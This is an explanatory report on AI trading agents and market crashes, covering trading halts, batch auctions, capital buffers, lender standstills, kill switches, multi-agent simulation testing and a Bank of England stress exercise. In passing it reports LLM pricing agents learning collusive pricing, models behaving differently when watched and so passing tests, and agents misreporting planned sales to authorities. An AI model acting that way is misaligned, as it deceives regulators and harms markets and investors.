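Halts may also fail to start when AI agents cause the fall. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) simulated LLM traders in a market with the American rule for single shares, which pauses trading when a price moves too far from its recent average. Trading never paused in 300 runs, across three models, in which 200 or 400 agents reacted to a headline. Nor did it pause in 1,500 runs in which agents reacted to replays of four hoaxes. In a crash that began outside the group of agents, trading paused twice per run, yet 400 agents built on a DeepSeek model still deepened the fall from 9.2 to 12.9 per cent.

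A price band around a recent average can fail to stop trading during a steady decline. If the band is 5 per cent wide on each side of a five-minute average and the price drops by 0.5 per cent a minute, the price stays only a little over 1 per cent below the average. After an hour it has fallen by 26 per cent without trading ever stopping. In the simulations, controls inside the trading software worked better. A faster decision path combined with hard limits on trades brought the fall in the outside crash back to 9.2 per cent, and kept the average deepest fall after the hoaxes to 1.3 per cent.

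In these simulations, it took more agents to crash a deeper market. In a market five times as deep as the basic one, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. That is about 1 per cent of the agentic trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, although all 1,500 would have to trade the same share on the same model's decisions.

### Auctions that remove the prize for speed

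Exchanges could also keep trading open but stop rewarding the fastest seller. In 2015 Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at one price. In the full order book shown earlier, buyers bid for 20 units at 99 and 20 at 98. If two agents each sell 20 units in continuous trading, the faster one gets 99 and the slower one 98. In a batch auction both get 98, so neither gains from being a millisecond ahead.

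Auctions may also keep market makers in the market, because within one interval faster traders cannot trade on a market maker's outdated quotes before it updates them. This lowers its risk of losses, so it can offer better prices and has less reason to withdraw.

With periodic auctions, an agent can still gain by selling in an earlier auction than the others. Auctions every tenth of a second would have made little difference to the gilt crisis, which lasted days. Longer intervals would gather more buyers, but they would become more like trading halts, which also give agents an incentive to sell before they start.

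### Buffers to build in calm times

As described earlier, spare capital lets a firm take a loss without selling, but only if the firm is allowed to use it. A bank with loans of 1,000 and capital of 130 just meets a supervisor's requirement to hold capital worth 13 per cent of its loans. After a loss of 20, it has capital of 110. If the requirement stays the same, the bank can support loans of only about 850 and must shrink. If 2 percentage points of the requirement are a buffer that the authority can release, the requirement can drop to 11 per cent and the bank can keep lending.

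Britain has such a buffer, currently 2 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted British lending. The Bank of England lowered it after the Brexit referendum and again when Covid-19 arrived. In 2019 the Bank doubled the buffer's normal level from about 1 per cent to 2, partly so that it would have more to release. Banks still hold extra capital above the requirements, sometimes several percentage points of their risk-weighted assets, partly because using the official buffers can trigger limits on dividends and other payments. The Bank wants to replace the various buffers with a single one that carries no automatic limits, and will review its progress at the end of 2027.

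These buffers apply to banks, but much of the selling now comes from elsewhere. According to the Bank's November record, hedge funds cutting their borrowing amplified the fall in AI-related shares after the American midterm elections. Market contacts also suggested that such funds had added to the rise in French government bond yields.

### Agreements to stay

Lenders can sometimes agree among themselves not to run. The best-known example is the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that began 1998 with about $4.7 billion in equity and about $125 billion in assets. It bet mainly that unusual gaps between the prices of similar bonds would close. The gaps widened after Russia defaulted in August, and by late September the fund had lost most of its equity.

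In 1998, each lender to the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management could have seized the fund's collateral and sold it. Many lenders held similar positions, so a rush to sell would have caused them losses too. On 23 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted a meeting of the lenders but contributed no money. Fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90 per cent of the fund. They sold its positions slowly and got their money back.

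The 1998 rescue of Long-Term Capital Management worked partly because the lenders were few and large, so each could see that its decision mattered. It also relied on more than promises, because the 14 firms that contributed came to own nearly the whole fund and would bear the loss from any hasty sale. Even so, at least one firm, Bear Stearns, refused to contribute. Ten years later the New York Fed gathered the leading banks again to discuss Lehman Brothers, but the talks ended without a rescue.

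Agreements can also cover whole countries. Under the Vienna Initiative, a 2009 arrangement with the International Monetary Fund and other public lenders, western European banks promised not to pull their money out of countries such as Romania and Hungary, where they owned subsidiaries. Ralph De Haas and colleagues found that banks that had signed were relatively stable lenders during the crisis. Banks that meant to stay anyway may have been more willing to sign, so the effect of the promise itself is harder to measure.

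Firms can also agree to a standstill in advance. In 2014, eighteen large banks signed a protocol that delays their right to close derivatives contracts when another bank enters an official rescue procedure. The delay is usually a day or two, long enough for an authority to move the contracts to a healthy firm.

### What makes a promise not to sell credible?

The kind of agreement needed to stop a race for the exit depends on whether an agent would want to break its promise if the others kept theirs. In the fund with θ at 0.55, staying pays 1.1 if everyone stays, and leaving pays 1. An agent that trusts the others to stay has no reason to leave, so a public statement may be enough, but an agent that doubts them may still leave.

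In the opening example of a hundred agents, each agent gained 4.9 by protecting itself, whatever the others did, but all lost when everyone did so. A promise alone would not hold, because each agent would still gain by breaking it. Each would have to either deposit more than 4.9, which it would lose if it broke the agreement, or hand over control of the asset until the danger had passed.

Software makes some of these devices easier to use. A program on a blockchain can lock an agent's fund shares until a set date. It can also make a promise to stay depend on what other agents promise. At a θ of 0.6, a run is impossible once 10 of the 30 active investors are sure to stay, so an agent's promise could take effect only if at least nine others make the same one. No agent would then bear the risk of committing first. The refund in Fu and colleagues' crowdfunding game gives backers similar protection.

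Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that programs able to read one another's code can cooperate even in games where selfish players otherwise would not, for example by cooperating only with exact copies of themselves. An LLM agent is harder to trust in this way because reading its weights does not reveal what it will do next week, and its owner can change the prompt. Other agents would have more reason to rely on an asset the agent has locked up than on its stated intentions.

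An investor that has promised to keep its shares can still protect itself by selling futures on the same index, but those sales also push prices down. A good agreement must therefore cover an investor's total exposure. It must also let agents leave when the bad news is true. If θ turned out to be 0.3, agents locked into the fund would receive 0.6 each instead of the 1 they could have had. So they would want an exit clause, and someone would have to decide when it applied.

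### When a standstill becomes a cartel

An agreement among competitors not to sell keeps the price higher than it would otherwise be, as a cartel does. If the asset has lost value, buyers pay too much. Agents that can keep such an agreement in a crisis can probably also keep an agreement to overcharge in normal times. Anand and colleagues review research in which Q-learning sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and later work in which LLM pricing agents did the same.

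Public involvement helps to distinguish a legitimate agreement from collusion. The New York Fed convened the lenders in 1998, and international institutions took part in the Vienna talks, so outsiders knew who had agreed to what. An agreement among trading agents would be easier to defend if an authority had approved it in advance and if it applied only in defined emergencies, expired quickly, and limited how fast members could sell but did not fix a price. A private channel that trading agents used every day to coordinate would be hard to distinguish from collusion, whatever its owners intended.

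### Switching agents off

If incentives and agreements both fail, authorities may want to stop the agents directly. Breeden raised this possibility in June 2026, in her speech to the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra. She argued that agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their goals drift from what their owners or the public want. She listed questions for research without committing the Bank of England to a remedy. The questions were whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, whether the agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or a kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty models cause a collapse.

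The Bank of England is studying these questions with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank. Their joint work, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), puts LLM portfolio managers into a simulated market and compares them with managers that follow fixed rules. It aims, among other things, to find what makes agents' decisions correlated and to try out interventions. In April, after a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened, Breeden told members of Parliament that tests would focus on herding that could deepen a sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026). By late September, Governor Bailey was calling for a kill switch ahead of formal regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

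Kill switches already exist inside firms. European rules require algorithmic traders to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The need for this was clear in August 2012, when faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent a flood of unwanted orders and lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. A kill switch is useful for stopping one broken program, but switching off a whole class of agents is riskier because some of them may be buying while others sell.

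The formula for the balance between forced sellers and patient buyers shows that the effect of switching off AI agents depends on how much they sell and buy. In the earlier example, m was 0.5 and each 1 per cent fall led to forced sales of 0.9 per cent of the market and purchases of 1.2 per cent, so a 2 per cent shock became a 1.7 per cent fall. If AI agents account for 0.6 percentage points of the sales and 0.3 of the purchases, switching them off reduces the fall to 1.5 per cent. If they account for 0.3 points of the sales and 0.9 of the purchases, switching them off increases it to 2.4 per cent. In that case, if their departure also removes enough orders from the order book to double m, the fall reaches 2.9 per cent.

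Shutting down trading agents can leave a market short of buyers, as partly happened in May 2010, when trading firms' own safeguards shut down their systems and serious bids for some shares disappeared. A switched-off agent's positions also remain open, and someone has to meet the margin calls. If agents can predict the shutdown, they may rush to sell before it, as investors do before a trading halt.

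A halt at least stops buyers and sellers together, so nobody has to sell when there are no bids. It is therefore probably safer to pause the market first, then switch off the malfunctioning agents and reopen with an auction. Milder steps could come before a halt. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which considers economies of AI agents in general, proposes circuit breakers that start by raising transaction costs or limiting how often particular agents can act, and end by pausing all non-essential activity. Higher costs would slow sellers without removing every quote, but they would also discourage buyers unless the exchange exempted them.

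A switch must also reach the right agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of British financial firms in which 46 per cent of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. For now, the firms running these agents can stop most of them. Retail customers' own agents may be harder to find. Anand and colleagues recommend safeguards that work whatever kind of AI is trading. Halts and exit prices fit that recommendation better than a switch, which can be used only after someone identifies the agents to stop.

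### A direct line between machines

Human officials took days to arrange the rescue of 1998 and the gilt purchases of 2022. Danielsson, who has developed the idea with Uthemann, proposes that authorities build AI systems that connect directly to those of financial firms. These links would let authorities compare how firms' systems respond to a rule, detect stress sooner and better understand the reasons for automated decisions.

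In a crisis, an authority could use such a link to do some of what the New York Fed did in 1998. Its system could ask each firm's agent how much it would sell if prices fell by another 5 per cent, then add up the answers. If the total was more than buyers could absorb, the authority could open a lending facility before the sales began, or tell every agent that the others were prepared to stay. In the fund game, that assurance would be enough to stop a panic if the agents believed it.

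The weak point is that the authority may not be able to believe what firms' agents tell it. An agent has a reason to understate its firm's planned sales if the truth would lead to restrictions, or to exaggerate them if that would get the firm a cheap loan. Danielsson himself suspects that firms do not know how they would react to extreme stress, and warns that AI systems can learn to influence one another in ways people cannot see. An authority could check past answers against actual trades, but few of those trades would come from a crisis. An error in the authority's own system would also reach every connected firm at once.

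## How can the danger be found before a crash?

Testing a trading agent on past prices shows how much the agent would have lost, but not how its sales would have affected the market. Suppose an agent sells half its holdings once the price is 4 per cent below its starting level. If the recorded price fell by 7.5 per cent, the agent loses 4 per cent on one half and 7.5 per cent on the other, an average of 5.75 per cent. The rule appears to save 1.75 percentage points, and that saving is real if only one small agent follows it.

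The result can reverse when many agents follow the same rule. In the simulated market described below, if such agents hold a fifth of the market, the same shock causes a fall of 13.75 per cent instead of 7.5 per cent. Each agent then loses about 10 per cent, more than if none of them had sold.

Nagaraj and Lee calculate the expected harm from a single agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and how far the damage spreads. When an agent sells in a falling market, how far the damage spreads depends on how many other agents are close to their own limits, so a developer cannot measure it by testing one agent alone.

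### A test with many copies

The developer first builds a market without the new agent. In this example, selling 1 per cent of the market lowers the price by 0.5 per cent, and patient buyers purchase 0.4 per cent of the market for each 1 per cent fall. A group of leveraged funds will sell 5 per cent of the market if the price falls by 8 per cent. The result of any shock is then

final fall = (shock + 0.5 × forced sales) ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 0.4)

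with forced sales as a percentage of the market. Without the new agent, a shock of 9 per cent becomes a fall of 7.5 per cent, because the buyers absorb part of it and the leveraged funds never reach their limit.

Next, the developer adds copies of the agent and repeats the run with different market shares and shocks. The table shows the final fall in each case.

| Share of the market held by copies | Shock of 3% | Shock of 6% | Shock of 9% |
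|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| 20% | 2.5% | 11.3% | 13.8% |

A developer who tested only the smallest shock would find no problem at any market share, because the price never falls far enough to trigger the rule. The market absorbs part of the larger shocks when the copies have a 1 per cent share, but amplifies them when the copies have a 10 per cent share.

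The size of the fall also depends on the other agents. When the copies hold 20 per cent and the shock is 6 per cent, the copies' sales push the price past the leveraged funds' limit, and those funds sell too. In the simulation, the price falls 11.3 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent without the leveraged funds.

The developer should also record how much selling occurs at each price, because an average over the whole fall would hide a sudden jump like the one caused by the clustered stop-loss orders described earlier.

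The developer can use these records to find the smallest market share at which the final fall exceeds the shock. This threshold is 4.8 per cent for a shock of 6 per cent. For a shock of 9 per cent it is only 2.4 per cent, because at that share the copies sell just enough to trigger the leveraged funds. The threshold is more useful than a pass-or-fail result, because an agent's market share can grow after its release.

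Agents that learn or use a language model may act differently each time, so they need many runs. The developer should test the version that will trade, because the Q-learning investors described earlier became too cautious only late in training. Replacing some copies with agents that have a different model or different limits also helps show whether the model or the safety rule is causing the agents to sell together. Other runs could begin with a false news report, a rise in margin requirements or the withdrawal of market makers.

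### What the simulated market leaves out

The results depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check in calm conditions. In the example, when copies hold 10 per cent of the market, a 6 per cent shock leads to a fall of 11 per cent if the patient buyers stay away, compared with 7.1 per cent if they buy. Nagaraj and Lee say the central problem they leave unsolved is fitting their models to data from real markets and deployed agents.

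Real traders would also adapt to the agent's rule, for example through the predatory trading described earlier. A simulation includes such responses only if its designer adds them or lets the other agents learn.

An agent might also recognise that it is being tested. In June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England compared AI models to teenagers, saying that they behave differently when someone is watching, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to check everything an agent does, FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports. If she is right, firms will have to rely more on tests before release, even though a model that behaves well only when watched could pass them.

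The developer does not know how much of the market already follows similar rules. If other firms' agents with the same trigger already hold 4 per cent of the market, the developer's agents need only another 0.8 per cent to reach a critical share of 4.8 per cent. A supervisor can collect this information from many firms and could combine it in a measure like Kohli's fragility index.

### The Bank of England's system-wide exercise

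The Bank of England has already run a test of this kind, with people instead of software making the decisions. It launched its first system-wide exploratory scenario in June 2023. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and central counterparties, which stand between the two sides of a trade and collect margin from both. Together, the firms accounted for more than 60 per cent of gilt trading. The Bank of England (2024) called the exercise the first of its kind in the world.

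The firms had to imagine two weeks of turmoil after a sudden geopolitical crisis. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, a hedge fund defaulted, and the extra yield that investors demanded on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points. The Bank gave the firms a daily account of events and prices for about 40 market variables. Each firm worked out its losses and reported what it would do.

The Bank then combined the answers, compared them and scaled them up to represent the whole market. It used the results to make the scenario worse, with a larger shock to corporate bonds and tighter lending, and asked the firms to reconsider their answers. The second round included some of the effects of the first round's decisions, effects that an ordinary stress test of one firm leaves out.

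Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls. They met most of their need for cash and collateral by handing over assets they already held, but many then sold assets to rebuild their reserves. Some firms cut risk as a precaution even though they were far from any limit.

The gilt market only just coped. Sales came to about £4.7 billion, compared with £38 billion in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis, but they used up 70 per cent of what banks were willing to hold before widening their spreads further. Another £0.5 billion of long-term gilt sales would have used up the rest.

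The corporate bond market did worse. Firms wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of highly rated sterling bonds, but banks were willing to take on only about £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85 per cent of that. Buyers looking for bargains arrived too slowly to fill the gap. The Bank concluded that prices would have to fall quickly before the bonds could be sold. It found no sign that this fall would trigger many further sales, but the fall itself could still amplify the shock.

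Many of those sales came from pension schemes refilling the reserves of their LDI funds. The larger reserves required since 2022 protected the gilt market in the exercise, but the schemes moved some of the selling to corporate bonds by rebuilding those reserves quickly.

### Firms that misjudged one another

The exercise also let the Bank compare what firms expected others to do with what those others planned to do. The largest mismatch was over repo, in which a firm borrows by selling a bond and agreeing to buy it back later at a slightly higher price. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo as one way to raise cash urgently, but over a third of those managers had at least one fund that every bank in the exercise would have refused.

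The banks had the money to lend and could borrow more from the central bank. They held back mainly because they worried that a borrower might default. The Bank described such decisions as "independently prudent", but the decisions would have left funds without cash they were relying on. A fund that discovers this in a real crisis may have to sell assets instead.

Firms also misjudged initial margin, the deposit that a central counterparty collects in case a member defaults. The typical member expected an increase nine times as large as the central counterparty's own estimate. Many members assumed that margin would rise as steeply as in recent crises, but the central counterparties' models already included those crises and so reacted less. This time the error made firms too cautious, but the Bank warned that the same method could lead them to expect too little margin in a different crisis.

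No single firm could have found these errors by testing itself. A fund might run a careful stress test in which it survives by borrowing from its bank, while the bank runs an equally careful test in which it survives by refusing to lend.

### How far the exercise applies to AI agents

The Bank does not treat the results as a forecast. They depended on the firms' holdings on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. A year later, the funds had become large borrowers. The Bank estimated that if the same kind of shock had hit at that point and banks had cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10 per cent, the funds might have sold up to £5 billion more gilts, which would have more than doubled total sales.

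Events in 2026 partly confirmed this concern. After the conflict in the Middle East began in February, hedge funds reducing their borrowing amplified the moves in gilt yields, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). But the repo market kept working, and the gilt market absorbed the sales. The Bank credited this partly to the stronger reserves of LDI funds and money market funds.

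Such an exercise could be more accurate for AI agents in one respect, because a firm could run its actual trading agent on the scenario and report its orders. A person who describes a plan months before a crisis may act differently when it comes. But two rounds would probably be too few, since agents that respond to each other within seconds could go through hundreds of rounds of selling in a day. The supervisor would therefore need to connect the agents to a shared simulated market. Project Logos, the joint work on simulated portfolio managers described earlier, is a step in that direction, though its agents are not the ones that firms use.

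The Bank's second exercise will not fill this gap. According to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*, the exercise began in December 2025 and covers private markets, such as company loans that investors do not trade on an exchange.

### What officials concluded in late 2026

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told members of Parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from the use of AI in financial markets (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). He said herding was a possible danger and that the Bank's job was to watch whether the technology developed as expected. By November 2026, Jakubowski reported, Hall was warning that trading agents could amplify volatility.

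The two statements differ less than they seem to, because the first was about the risk in 2025 and the second was about what agents could do. In November 2026 the committee still thought that firms made only limited use of agents in the functions most important to the financial system, according to Business Quarter. But it wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. Like Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, it also warned that agents could speed up deposit withdrawals.

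In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England cited recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in interacting groups. In the summary, the Bank linked these developments mainly to cyberattacks, operational failures and dependence on the same technology providers.

American officials expressed similar concerns. In the Federal Reserve's November survey, 87 per cent of its contacts named AI as an important risk to the financial system, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The figure is weak evidence about trading agents, because the contacts' worries included cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if those companies' earnings disappoint. Barr also warned that AI models could trade like a herd and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate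 markets.

In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank also emphasised cyber threats, reliance on a few providers, and the high valuations and growing debt of AI companies.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has drawn up 12 practices for using AI responsibly. According to Business Quarter, they cover areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Following them could make each firm's agents more reliable, but a firm could do well in all four areas and still have the same selling rule as its competitors.

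### Evidence from live markets

Hedge funds selling to protect themselves amplified some market moves in 2026, such as those in gilts. The Bank's explanation is about the funds' debts. Some of the funds may have used AI to decide when to sell, but the explanation would be the same either way, so it is not evidence for or against a role for AI agents.

The phrase "AI sell-off" adds to the confusion because it usually means that investors are selling shares in AI companies. The Bank attributed part of the year's volatility to repeated swings in what investors expected those companies to earn. People can cause such a fall without trading agents.

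To trace a fall to AI agents, investigators would need to know which trades the agents made. Business Quarter reports that financial firms will have to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. According to Reuters, Barr warned that banks may be unable to confirm even whether a customer has authorised an agent that tries to use the customer's account.

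If trading records identified agents reliably, investigators could measure how much the agents bought and sold for each 1 per cent fall in price, and compare those amounts with the developers' simulations. Agents that sold heavily in a crash would not necessarily have made it worse, since other investors might have sold just as much in their place. Investigators would also need to estimate what would have happened without the agents, for example by comparing similar shares that agents held in different amounts before the fall.
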